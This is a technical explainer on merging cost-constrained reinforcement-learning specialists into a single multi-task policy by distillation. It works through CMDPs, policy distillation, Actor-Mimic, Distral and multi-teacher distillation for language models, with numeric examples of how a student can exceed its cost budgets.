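# Distilling constraint-satisfying reinforcement-learning specialists into one safe multi-task policy

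## What does it mean to merge safe specialists into one policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. When an agent could do damage, researchers often add a second number, a cost, and require the agent to keep it under a limit, such as a maximum number of collisions per episode (one run of the task from start to finish). A team with several tasks can train a specialist agent for each task, each with its own cost limit, and then train one network, the student, to reproduce them all. This last step is called distillation. It does not guarantee that the student will stay within the limits, because it compares the student's actions with the specialists' actions, while the limits apply to the total cost of the student's actions.

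### One task and its budget

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), for example, is a set of simulated environments in which a robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazardous areas and fragile or moving objects. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, reports experiments in these environments. Each episode lasted 1,000 time steps, each step with an unsafe interaction incurred a cost of 1, and the limit on the expected cost per episode was 25.

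A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t so that distant rewards count for less. Because both the policy and the environment can be random, theory works with the expected return, J_R(π). Put a cost function C in place of the reward function R, and the same sum gives the expected cost:

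J_C(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t C(s_t, a_t) ]

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a sequential decision problem with a reward to maximise and one or more expected costs to keep under stated limits. With a single cost, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the budget. Ray and colleagues left out the discount (γ = 1), so their budget of 25 has a plain reading: on average, at most 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, or 2.5 per cent.

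The budget changes what the best policy looks like. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary decision problem always has a best policy that picks one fixed action in each state, but a CMDP may require a policy that chooses at random. Suppose a slow route costs 10, a fast and better-rewarded route costs 40, and the budget is 25. The best policy takes each route half the time, for an expected cost of 25. A student that copied this policy slightly wrong and took the fast route 60 per cent of the time would have an expected cost of 28, which is over the budget.

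### How a specialist learns to stay within budget

A common way to train a specialist is the Lagrangian method, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. The agent maximises R(s,a) − λC(s,a), where the Lagrange multiplier λ is an adjustable weight. Training alternates between two updates. First, any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy against the current combined reward. Then λ changes by a small step size times J_C(π) − d, the measured cost minus the budget, but never falls below zero. With a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 25, a measured cost of 30 raises λ by 0.05, and a measured cost of 18 lowers it by 0.07.

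The adjustment matters because good fixed penalty weights are hard to guess. Roy and colleagues tried fixed penalties on a navigation task. With two behavioural requirements, only two of 49 combinations of weights gave a policy that met both and still navigated well. With three requirements, none of the 343 combinations gave a policy that met all three and navigated well.

Lagrangian specialists greatly reduce constraint violations but don't eliminate them. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, Ray and colleagues compared how far each final policy exceeded its cost budget with the overshoot of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. A Lagrangian version of PPO had 2.6 per cent of PPO's overshoot and 24 per cent of its return. The environments were dense with obstacles and the settings were hand-tuned, so results may differ elsewhere. Anyone using such policies as teachers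 therefore needs to measure their compliance before measuring the student's. Because λ falls whenever cost is below budget, a specialist will also tend to finish close to its budget wherever more risk brings more reward, which leaves little slack for a student's mistakes.

### Copying a policy

In distillation, the specialist teaches a student policy. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, give the example of a driving agent that learns to handle dangerous situations by mimicking an expert. The training algorithm takes a state, looks up the specialist's probabilities for each action, and nudges the student's probabilities towards them. Policy distillation, Actor-Mimic and Distral are three published methods for doing this with many tasks at once.

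To nudge one distribution towards another, the algorithm needs a measure of how far apart they are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For specialist π_i and student π_S in state s it is

KL(π_i ‖ π_S) = Σ_a π_i(a|s) log[ π_i(a|s) / π_S(a|s) ]

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ, but its value depends on their order. Suppose that, in a state just in front of a hazard, the specialist brakes with probability 0.999 and otherwise accelerates, while the student brakes with probability 0.9 and otherwise accelerates. The divergence from specialist to student, as in the formula, is about 0.10 (with natural logarithms), and the divergence from student to specialist is about 0.37. If the specialist's probability of accelerating shrank towards zero, the first number would level off near 0.105 and the second would grow without limit. The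 specialist-first order penalises a student mainly for leaving out what the specialist does, while the student-first order penalises it mainly for doing what the specialist avoids. Neither order contains the cost function, so a student that disagreed just as much about two harmless actions would receive the same penalty.

The states matter as well as the actions. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

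x_π(s,a) = (1/Z) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a), with Z = Σ_t γ^t

Roy and colleagues use the occupancy measure x_π to rewrite expected cost as Z times the average of C(s,a) under x_π. In Safety Gym, Z is 1,000, and a policy exactly on budget has 0.025 of its occupancy measure on unsafe steps. A student's cost therefore depends on the states the student itself reaches, which may differ from the states used to compare it with the specialist.

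### Many tasks, many budgets

Now let there be n tasks. Task i has its own reward, its own cost and its own budget d_i, and a specialist π_i whose expected cost J_i(π_i) on that task is at most d_i. Merging asks for one student π_S that earns good reward on all the tasks and satisfies

J_i(π_S) ≤ d_i for every i = 1, …, n

The student's added cost on task i is J_i(π_S) − J_i(π_i). The student violates the constraints if any of the n inequalities fails, so if a specialist has a cost of 24 and the limit is 25, the student's added cost on that task can be at most 1.

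Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CDCP*, state nearly the same problem for a policy trained on stored data instead of on specialists. Their objective averages reward over the tasks, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another, but it imposes the cost limit on each task separately. Jin, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Constraint Heterogeneity*, study a single problem with several costs. They look for one policy that meets N constraints when each of N trainers can observe only one of them. Their trainers share one reward function and one set of dynamics, and they combine policies by averaging network parameters. In the merging problem, rewards and dynamics may differ between tasks, as well as constraints.

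A single policy may not be able to satisfy all n inequalities at once. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, note that the best policy for one task may break the constraint on another, and they have to assume that some single policy satisfies every task's constraint with a margin. For merging, much depends on whether the student receives a task label. A student with the label could in principle behave exactly like specialist i on task i, so a solution exists whenever the specialists are within budget, though training may not find it. Without the label, there may be no solution even when every specialist is within budget. Suppose one task assigns a cost of 10 to turning left at a fork, another assigns a cost of 10 to turning right at an identical-looking fork, and both budgets are 4. The student's two expected costs always add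 up to 10, so at least one exceeds its budget.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Calling a merged policy safe can mean that its expected cost is within budget on every task, that its expected cost is within budget on average across tasks, or that it never enters an unsafe state. The n inequalities above express the first meaning.

A student with expected costs of 30 and 18 on two tasks, each with a budget of 25, exceeds the first task's budget by 5, even though its average cost is 24 when the tasks are equally frequent. If the first task accounts for 60 per cent of episodes, the average rises to 25.2, which is also over 25.

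| Expected costs (budgets 25 and 25) | Within budget on every task | Within budget on average | Never unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 18 | No | Yes | No |
| 24 and 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0 and 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Good reporting keeps unused budget on one task from hiding excess cost on another. Ray and colleagues average max(0, cost − budget) over environments. Without their normalisation, the student with costs of 30 and 18 against a budget of 25 on each task would score 2.5, while a plain average of cost minus budget gives −1. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the largest ratio of cost to limit across several constraints on one task. Applied across tasks, this measure would give 30/25 = 1.2, where anything above 1 is a violation.

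Guan and colleagues ran MTDiff, an existing multi-task method with no safety constraint, on nine simulated driving tasks, and it earned high reward at a cost far above what they considered acceptable. They then extended safe single-task methods to the nine tasks. Some kept the cost within its threshold but gave up a lot of reward, and others stayed far above it. The reported curves are means over the nine tasks, so even the methods that met the threshold have been shown to be safe only on average. The experiment shows that a shared policy does not become safe by itself, but none of the methods distilled trained specialists.

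Never entering an unsafe state is a much stricter demand. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety constraint. One of the most popular limits expected cumulative cost, while the strictest require every step to be safe with probability 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an intermediate requirement, that the agent stay in safe states for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

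*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of a policy that meets a damage limit in expectation but often exceeds it in individual episodes. At each step the agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right and stop. To hold expected damage at 5, the optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 every time. The chance of six or more units of damage is then (5/6)^6, so about a third of all episodes exceed 5, and about 16 per cent reach 10 or more. A policy that goes left five times and then stops earns the same expected return and never exceeds 5. The random policy's high-damage episodes do not violate the budget, because it constrains only expected damage. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) make the related objection that expected-cost limits treat rare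 severe events as equal to frequent mild ones.

A very small budget does narrow the gap. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. If a policy meets a budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, the probability that an episode contains any is at most 1%, but a budget of 25 gives no useful limit on that probability.

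### Why merge at all

Given these complications, a team could keep the n specialists and switch between them. Merging them, however, leaves only one network to store, update and run, which matters on a robot with limited memory. It may also let tasks share skills. A network that has learned to steer around an obstacle in one task might need less data to do so in the next, although the same sharing can let one task interfere with another.

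Distillation also avoids joint training from scratch. Guan and colleagues observe that when one network learns many tasks together, tasks with larger losses can dominate training and interfere with the rest, and errors in the estimated costs of several tasks make safety harder to ensure. With separate specialists, a team can solve each constrained problem separately and check the result before combining anything. This also helps in the cases Jin and colleagues describe, where cost signals are private or expensive to collect and no single trainer can see all of them. These advantages give no reason to expect the merged policy to be safer than its teachers.

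There appears to be no published run of Actor-Mimic or Distral with constrained specialists that reports cost task by task. The evidence has to come from theory, worked examples and experiments on closely related set-ups, and it bears on these questions:

- Do the targets that a distillation algorithm gives the student still respect the budgets, before any copying error?
- How much cost can imperfect copying add, and does sharing one network between tasks add more?
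- Which violations have researchers measured in merged policies?
- Can a Lagrangian penalty during the student's training remove violations, or does the student need a shield, a mechanism outside the policy that blocks or corrects unsafe actions before they take effect?

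## How do policy distillation, Actor-Mimic and Distral make one policy out of many?

Policy distillation and Actor-Mimic, both from 2015, train one network to copy several already trained agents. Distral, from 2017, trains the task policies and a shared policy together, so that each influences the other. Researchers tested all three on video games and simulated mazes, with agents that had a reward but no cost limit. Developers of large language models now use a closely related method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, to combine models they have trained for different skills.

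### Policy distillation

*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) started from deep Q-networks (DQNs), agents that play Atari video games from the images on the screen. For each action, a DQN outputs a Q-value rather than a probability. The Q-value estimates the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

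A student could copy the teacher's Q-values by minimising the squared error between them and its own. On the Atari game Breakout, a student trained this way reached only 34 per cent of its teacher's score. In many Atari states the Q-values of all the actions are nearly equal, so tiny differences decide which action the agent takes, but squared error gives those differences almost no weight. A student trained to copy only the teacher's top action did better, reaching 78 per cent on Breakout. However, this method treats the top action as clearly the best even when others are nearly tied with it, so the student also copies the noise in the teacher's estimates.

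The version that worked best turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax function:

p(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how strongly the probabilities favour the top action. If two actions have Q-values of 1.00 and 1.02, the better one gets a probability of 0.505 at τ = 1, 0.55 at τ = 0.1 and 0.88 at τ = 0.01. Rusu and colleagues tried four temperatures between 1 and 0.001 and chose 0.01. The student minimises KL(p ‖ π_S), the KL divergence with the teacher's distribution p as the first argument. With this loss, the Breakout student reached 95 per cent of its teacher's score and the Q\*bert student reached 155 per cent. The choice of loss hardly mattered on Freeway and Pong, the other two games in the comparison. A temperature of 0.01 brings the target close to always taking the top action, which is harmless for a DQN but may not be for a specialist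 that has to randomise to meet its budget.

Training runs as follows:

1. The teacher plays the game, with 5 per cent of its actions chosen at random so that it sees a wider range of situations.
2. A memory stores the screen images and the teacher's Q-values, up to 10 hours of play.
3. After each new hour of play, the student makes 10,000 updates on small batches from the memory.

The student never acts during training. It only sees states that its teacher reached.

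When there are several games, each teacher fills its own memory, and the student draws its batches from one game's memory at a time. The student has shared layers that process the image and a separate small output network for each game. A game label selects the output network both during and after training, so the student is task-conditioned. In the three-game version, the games share about 90 per cent of the parameters.

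The three-game student averaged 117 per cent of its teachers' scores, while a DQN of the same design trained directly on the three games together averaged 84 per cent. For ten games, Rusu and colleagues trained a student four times the size of one teacher on 34,000 hours of play, and it averaged 89 per cent of its teachers' scores. They did not compare it with a jointly trained DQN, because in preliminary runs such a DQN did no better than chance on most of the ten games. They started each test from positions that professional human players had reached, to check that the students had not simply memorised sequences of moves.

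The ten-game average is a geometric mean of widely varying results. The student scored 155 per cent of its teacher's score on Seaquest, 55 per cent on Beamrider and 32 per cent on Space Invaders. A student that copied only the Space Invaders teacher, with a quarter of that teacher's parameters, had reached 79 per cent, so the loss on that game came mostly from the move to ten games rather than from copying. Rusu and colleagues attribute the scores above 100 per cent to distillation acting as a regulariser that smooths out the teacher's errors. Those scores deserve some caution, though, because a student that beats its teacher also behaves differently from it, and nobody measured what else had changed.

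### Actor-Mimic

In the same year Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a similar scheme, again with DQN teachers and Atari games. They also pass the Q-values through a softmax, but with a temperature of 1, and the student minimises the cross-entropy

L_i(θ) = −Σ_a π_i(a|s) log π_S(a|s; θ)

where π_i is the softmaxed policy of teacher i and θ stands for the student's parameters. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from teacher to student plus the teacher's own entropy, a measure of how random the teacher is. The student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so in any given state the two losses push the student in the same direction.

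Whether the teacher or the student plays the game makes a bigger difference. In Actor-Mimic, the student chooses the actions, except for 10 per cent that are random, and the teacher supplies its action probabilities for the states the student reaches. This is on-policy distillation. Parisotto and colleagues also tried sampling actions from the teacher, but found that sampling from the student gave the best results.

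The student also differs in its output layer, which has a single set of 18 outputs, one for each action an Atari player can take. During a given game, the program ignores the outputs for actions that are not valid in that game. Apart from this filter, the student gets no indication of which game it is playing, so it has to recognise the game from the picture. This is easy because Atari games look very different from each other. If two tasks looked identical, like the two forks in the previous section, the same design would produce a task-blind student.

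Actor-Mimic has an optional second loss, feature regression. A network's last hidden layer holds a list of numbers, its features, from which the output layer computes the final values. Feature regression trains a small extra network f_i to predict the teacher's features from the student's, with the loss

‖ f_i(h_S(s)) − h_i(s) ‖²

where h_S and h_i are the features of the student and of teacher i. If the prediction is perfect, the student's features contain everything that the teacher's do. Parisotto and colleagues switched this loss off when they tested how well one student could play many games. They used it when the student served as the starting point for learning a new game, and there its effect was uneven. On Star Gunner, after 5 million frames of training, a DQN that started from a student with feature regression scored about 36,000, against 4,000 for one that started from a student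 without it and 1,500 for one with a random start. On Robotank both kinds of student were a worse starting point than random parameters.

The paper includes a convergence theorem. It covers a student that alternates between playing with its current policy and fitting the teacher on the states it has just visited, and it shows that the sequence of policies settles on a single solution. The assumptions are strong:

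- The student's Q-values are a linear function of fixed features of the state.
- The loss includes weight decay, a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero.
- Under every policy the student might use, it can get from any state to any other and does not fall into a fixed cycle.
- The rule that turns Q-values into actions changes smoothly as the Q-values change. The usual rule, "take the top action most of the time", does not, because it jumps when two actions swap places.

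The experiments used a deep network without weight decay, so the theorem does not cover them. Even where it applies, the solution may still differ from the teacher's policy, because weight decay pulls the student away from an exact match and a linear function of fixed features may be unable to represent the teacher. The same analysis limits how much less reward the student can earn than its teacher over a long task, and the same kind of limit can be derived for constraint cost.

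In the main test, one student with the same architecture as a single teacher learned eight games. Its performance stabilised after about 5 million frames per game, while the teachers had trained for up to 50 million. Parisotto and colleagues describe the student as close to expert level on seven of the eight games, which is generous because its mean score was 59 per cent of the teacher's on Crazy Climber and 68 per cent on Space Invaders. On Atlantis it reached 288 per cent, but the teacher for that game was erratic, with a mean score of about 57,000 late in training and a best score of 541,000. The student's scores varied less than the teachers' on six of the eight games.

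Five games appear in both Atari studies. The table gives the student's mean score as a percentage of its teacher's.

| Game | Policy distillation (ten games) | Actor-Mimic (eight games) |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 71 | 127 |
| Enduro | 129 | 109 |
| Pong | 100 | 78 |
| Seaquest | 155 | 28 |
| Space Invaders | 32 | 68 |

The studies differ in network size, temperature, amount of training and starting positions, so the table can't be used to decide which method is better. It does show that it is hard to predict which tasks a student will do badly on. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that their student did poorly on Seaquest because its teacher played the game badly. That can't be the whole explanation, since DQNs are weak at Seaquest in both studies and the student in the other study beat its teacher there by half. For a merged policy with a budget on every task, this unevenness across tasks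 matters more than either study's average score.

### Distral

Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, had a different aim. They wanted related tasks to help each other during learning, without the interference that arises when one network trains on all of them. Their method keeps a separate policy π_i for each task and adds a shared policy π_0, and it trains everything together. The objective to maximise is

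J = Σ_i E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R_i(s_t,a_t) − c_KL log[ π_i(a_t|s_t) / π_0(a_t|s_t) ] − c_Ent log π_i(a_t|s_t) ) ]

where the expectation for task i is over episodes in which π_i acts. The first term inside the brackets is the task's reward. The term with c_KL is a penalty on divergence from the shared policy: a task policy pays for taking actions that π_0 would rarely take. The term with c_Ent is a bonus for staying random, which keeps the agent exploring.

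Without the bonus for randomness, an easy task can prevent the others from being learned. If one task is solved early while the rewards in the rest are hard to find, the shared policy moves towards the easy task's solution and pulls the other task policies with it. These soon repeat the same fixed behaviour and never find their own tasks' rewards.

With π_0 held fixed, the best task policy has a simple form. Write α = c_KL/(c_KL + c_Ent) and β = 1/(c_KL + c_Ent). Then

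π_i(a|s) ∝ π_0(a|s)^α exp(β A_i(s,a))

where A_i(s,a) is the advantage of action a, that is, how much better it is on task i than the state's overall value, with the penalty and the bonus counted in. The task policy is thus a compromise between what the shared policy does and what the task rewards. Suppose c_KL and c_Ent are both 0.5, so that α is 0.5 and β is 1. At some junction the shared policy turns right with probability 0.9, but on this task turning left is better by 2 units of advantage. The formula gives a probability of 0.71 for turning left. If the shared policy had been indifferent, the probability would have been 0.88.

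With the task policies held fixed, the best π_0 is the one that makes their actions as likely as possible, counted over all the states they visit. In terms of the occupancy measures x_i of the task policies, the solution is

π_0(a|s) = Σ_i x_i(s,a) / Σ_i Σ_b x_i(s,b)

So π_0 is the centroid policy, an average of the task policies weighted at each state by how often each one visits that state. If one task policy passes a junction three times as often as another, and the two always turn in opposite directions, π_0 takes the first policy's turn with probability 0.75. It chooses at random where neither task policy does, and its cost on either task can differ from both of theirs.

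Distral can alternate between these two steps, improving each π_i with soft Q-learning, a variant of Q-learning that keeps the policy partly random, and then refitting π_0. With deep networks, improving all the policies at once by gradient ascent on J is usually faster.

There are two ways to build the networks. In the one-column version every task policy has its own network and so does π_0, and only the penalty connects them. In the two-column version each task policy adds the output h_0 of the shared network to the output f_i of a task network:

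π_i(a|s) ∝ exp( α h_0(a|s) + β f_i(a|s) )

The task network only has to learn how the task differs from the shared behaviour. Anything π_0 has learned is available to all tasks at once, and the rewards from all tasks train the shared network directly.

Teh and colleagues first tested Distral on a small grid with two rooms joined by a corridor. Each task had its goal in a different place. The agent received a reward of -0.1 for every step, -0.5 for walking into a wall and +1 for reaching the goal. Agents learned faster with Distral than with soft Q-learning run separately on each task. The shared policy's inputs were the agent's position, previous action and previous reward, but not the goal's location. In the corridor, it learned to keep the agent moving in the same direction, which is useful for reaching any goal in the other room.

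The larger experiments used DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment that the agent sees in first person, and three sets of tasks: eight mazes, four navigation tasks and eight levels of laser tag. The baseline was A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained separately on each task, jointly on all of them, or with a two-column network but no KL penalty. On the mazes, all the Distral versions learned faster than the A3C versions and finished with higher scores. They were also more stable. Each algorithm had 36 runs (four in each of nine settings), and a much larger share of the Distral runs ended well. The navigation results were similar. The laser tag levels are more varied, and some need skills, such as jumping, that others do not. On these levels Distral clearly beat joint training but was not significantly better than separate A3C agents, which were the best baseline.

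With Actor-Mimic and policy distillation, it is clear which network to deploy, but Distral offers a choice between the task policies and the shared policy π_0. The task policies earn the most reward on their own tasks, but they need a task label and save no memory, since there are still n task networks plus the shared one. π_0 is a single network, but it is task-blind. Teh and colleagues scored π_0 alone on the mazes and the navigation tasks, and found that it did best in the two-column versions. It also did better without the bonus for randomness, probably because the bonus lets the task policies move further from π_0. They suggest ways to improve π_0 "if that is of interest", so it was mainly a means of helping the task policies. They did not score it on laser tag, where the tasks differ most and a task-blind average is least likely to work.

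Distral also differs structurally from Actor-Mimic in how it treats the teachers. Actor-Mimic copies finished specialists without changing them, while Distral keeps pulling its task policies toward π_0 throughout training. If a team had already trained its specialists and checked their constraint costs, running Distral on them would change them, and the earlier check would no longer be valid. Freezing the specialists and fitting only π_0 would avoid this, but that is ordinary policy distillation into a student with no task input.

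### Who should generate the training data?

Policy distillation trains the student on states that the teacher visits. Distral similarly trains π_0 on states that the task policies visit, while Actor-Mimic uses states that the student visits. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared training on the teacher's states with training on the student's in 1,000 randomly generated 20-by-20 grid worlds. The teachers were Q-learning agents that took a random action 10 per cent of the time.

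Students that generated their own data needed, on average, about a third as many training steps to match the teacher's reward as students trained on teacher-generated data. They also agreed more closely with the teacher in the states they reached themselves, which are the states a deployed student acts in. Teacher-generated data did better only on agreement in the states the teacher reaches. Other students trained on states drawn uniformly from the whole grid. They eventually matched the teacher best over the grid as a whole, but they took about ten times as long to recover its reward as students that generated their own data, and uniform sampling is impractical when there are too many states to cover.

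The gap arises because a teacher that rarely varies its behaviour follows a narrow path through the environment. The teacher may act well off that path, but its data contain no examples from there, so a student that makes a small mistake and leaves the path has nothing to imitate. The advantage of student-generated data shrank as the teachers became more random, which fits this explanation. It may also explain why Rusu and colleagues did well enough with teacher data, since their teachers made some random moves and so sometimes left the path.

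When the student generates its own training data, the usual update moves it towards the teacher in the states it has visited, but ignores that a changed student will visit different states. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the update is therefore not, in general, the gradient of any loss function. In the simplest setting, where the student stores separate probabilities for each state, it still converges to the teacher, but it may not converge if it also learns from reward. They construct a small example in which the teacher can tell two states apart and the student cannot, and the student's policy cycles forever. Adding a reward term that penalizes the student for disagreeing with the teacher in the next state restores convergence. Adding a cost penalty to keep the student within a budget can cause the same problem, because the penalty enters the update in the same way as a reward.

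Flawed teachers are a separate problem. In another test, Czarnecki and colleagues corrupted 25 per cent of a teacher's decisions. Students that copied it faithfully scored 2 to 4 points, and adding the environment's reward to the loss raised this to about 6.5. The best method reached about 7 by copying the teacher only in states where the teacher's expected return was higher than the student's own. Because that filter depends only on reward, with a cautious specialist it could switch off copying in the states where the specialist gives up reward to stay within budget.

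All these experiments used small grid worlds with known rules. Czarnecki and colleagues leave open how the methods compare when used with deep networks on large problems.

### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, developers copy one model several times, train each copy in a different skill, and then distil the copies into a single model of the original size. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers have reported using this method.

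Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes one such pipeline in detail, for a language model with 314 billion parameters. The pipeline has seven teachers, one each for software tool use, professional documents, software engineering, long documents (including when to decline to answer), mathematics, code and science, and chat. Six learned by reinforcement learning, and the software-engineering teacher learned from examples of successful solutions. The company trained the teachers separately because the tasks differ greatly in how long they take to grade and also differ in how much their rewards vary, and because training on them together would link unrelated failures. The chat teacher covers safety, meaning good responses to harmful or sensitive requests, as well as dialogue quality and instruction following.

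The student starts from the same checkpoint as the teachers. For each prompt, training goes through these steps:

1. The student writes a response.
2. The program passes the response to the teacher for that prompt's domain.
3. For every token y_t in the response, the teacher reports the probability that it would have given to that token.
4. The program computes the log-ratio d_t = log[ π_i(y_t) / π_S(y_t) ], where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far.
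5. The update makes a token more likely if d_t is positive and less likely if d_t is negative, in proportion to its size.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.4, d_t is about 0.7 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher instead gave it 0.02, d_t is about −2.3 and the token becomes much less likely.

The average of −d_t over the student's own choices is KL(π_S ‖ π_i). This order, with the student first, is often called reverse KL; policy distillation and Actor-Mimic put the teacher first. Student-first seems the right order for safety, given the braking example in the previous section. But a program that scores only the sampled tokens gets direct information about a bad choice only when the student makes it. If that happens once in 1,000 visits to a state, about 999 of those visits give no direct information about the bad choice. The update also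 scores each token only by its own log-ratio, not by its effect on the rest of the text, which is the same gap that Czarnecki and colleagues found in Actor-Mimic's update.

Motif Technologies used batches of 512 responses, one per prompt, each up to 163,840 tokens long, and lowered the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ during training. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so the program dropped tokens for which the ratio between the two fell outside 0.5 to 5. The student learned only from the teachers, without task rewards or the common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. The main results compare Motif 3 with other companies' models, not with its seven teachers, so they don't measure how much of each teacher's skill it kept.

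Liang and colleagues did measure this. They trained six specialists from one checkpoint, long enough that the specialists ended up far from it, and calculated how much of their average gain over the checkpoint the merged student recovered. With a plain version of the method, the student recovered 30 per cent and scored lower than the checkpoint on business tasks that involve tool use (69.3 against 72.9). With their own version, it recovered 97 per cent, and on its weakest capability it still had 98.9 per cent of the specialist's score.

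They achieved this with several changes. The student starts from the average of the parameters of the original checkpoint and all the specialists. It trains on questions that the specialist can answer and the original checkpoint cannot. A frozen copy of the initial student serves as a seventh teacher to preserve the student's existing capabilities. All teachers have equal weight in the loss. A short final round of training then targets whichever capability still lags.

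Liang and colleagues also removed these parts one at a time from the main stage of training, which by itself recovered 91 per cent:

| Change | Share of the specialists' gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3 |
| Start from the original checkpoint | 71.4 |
| Score only the sampled token | 72.6 |
| Weight every token equally | 60.7 |
| No frozen copy as a teacher | 60.8 |

Weighting every token equally gives tasks with longer responses more influence. Responses on general reasoning averaged 5,500 tokens and those on perception 1,100, so one reasoning question counted as much as five perception questions. Motif Technologies scores only the sampled token, but its teachers may have stayed closer to the student, and the loss of accuracy could then be smaller. Most of the benchmarks behind these figures are internal to the company where Liang and colleagues worked. When they repeated the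 main comparison with public models and data, the lead over the best earlier method was much smaller, at 97.5 per cent against 94.1.

### No cost in the loss

Any of these schemes could use constrained specialists as teachers. Rusu and colleagues note that their method is not tied to DQNs, and a specialist trained with a Lagrangian version of PPO already outputs probabilities, so it would not need the softmax step. Whatever that specialist had learned about cost would reach the student only through those probabilities. Neither the KL divergence nor the other terms in these losses include cost. Feature regression compares features, and Distral adds reward and a bonus for randomness. The losses also leave out the budget d_i, so they would treat a specialist with a budget of 25 collisions the same as one with a budget of 100.

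## Can the copied targets themselves break a budget?

A student that knows which task it is performing, and that matches the specialist's action probabilities in every state, has the specialist's expected cost. The probability of any particular episode is

ρ(s_0) · π(a_0|s_0) · P(s_1|s_0,a_0) · π(a_1|s_1) · …

where ρ is the distribution of start states and P gives the probability of each next state. The environment fixes ρ and P, and the student and the specialist share the same π, so every episode is equally likely under both. Their expected costs are therefore equal, and so are their chances of a very costly episode. The match only has to hold in states that the specialist can reach, because the student never gets to any others.

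The argument assumes that the student starts where the specialist started. A two-state example in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this can matter. In its simplest version, only the first step counts. An agent that starts in the right-hand state gets a reward of 1 and a safety score of 1 whatever it does. An agent that starts in the left-hand state can stay, for a reward and a score of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a score of −1. The average score must be at least 0. If three-quarters of episodes start on the left, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3, which makes the average score exactly 0. If every episode starts on the left, the same policy averages −1/3, so even a perfect copy would violate the constraint. Testing a constrained student from new start positions, as Rusu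 and colleagues did with their Atari students, would therefore measure a different expected cost from the one the budget limits.

With the same start states, a student that copies its targets perfectly can break a budget only if the specialist was already over it or the algorithm gave the student targets other than the specialist's probabilities, and both can easily happen.

### Targets that lose the specialist's randomness

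The best policy in the two-state example is randomized, as in many CMDPs. It earns an average reward of 0.5, while the only deterministic policy that meets the constraint earns 0.25. Altman's 1999 textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference for randomized policies of this kind.

Very few states may need the randomness. Finding the best policy for a CMDP is a linear programme, a problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. The unknowns are the entries of the occupancy measure, and the constraints are one equation for each state plus the budget. A linear programme that has a solution has one with no more non-zero entries than constraints. It follows from standard theory that, with a single budget, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. A student that always took such a specialist's most probable action could match it in every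 other state and still have a very different cost.

A single decision is enough to show the problem. The risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the safe action has a reward and a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.25. The best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.25. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, use almost the same example, with a budget of 0.3, as a first test of their training method.

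If the specialist stores values rather than probabilities, as a DQN does, the natural target is Q_R − λQ_C, where Q_R is the value for future reward and Q_C is the value for future cost. This combined value is 1 − λ for the risky action and 0 for the safe one. If λ is below 1, the risky action has the higher value, and a student that copies the top action has a cost of 1. If λ is above 1, the student never takes the risky action and earns nothing. If λ is exactly 1, the actions tie, so taking the risky action a quarter of the time has the same combined value as taking it always or never.

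A softmax avoids the sudden jump, but its result depends on both λ and the temperature. The table gives the target's expected cost in this example, where the budget is 0.25.

| Target | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top action only | 1 | tie | 0 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
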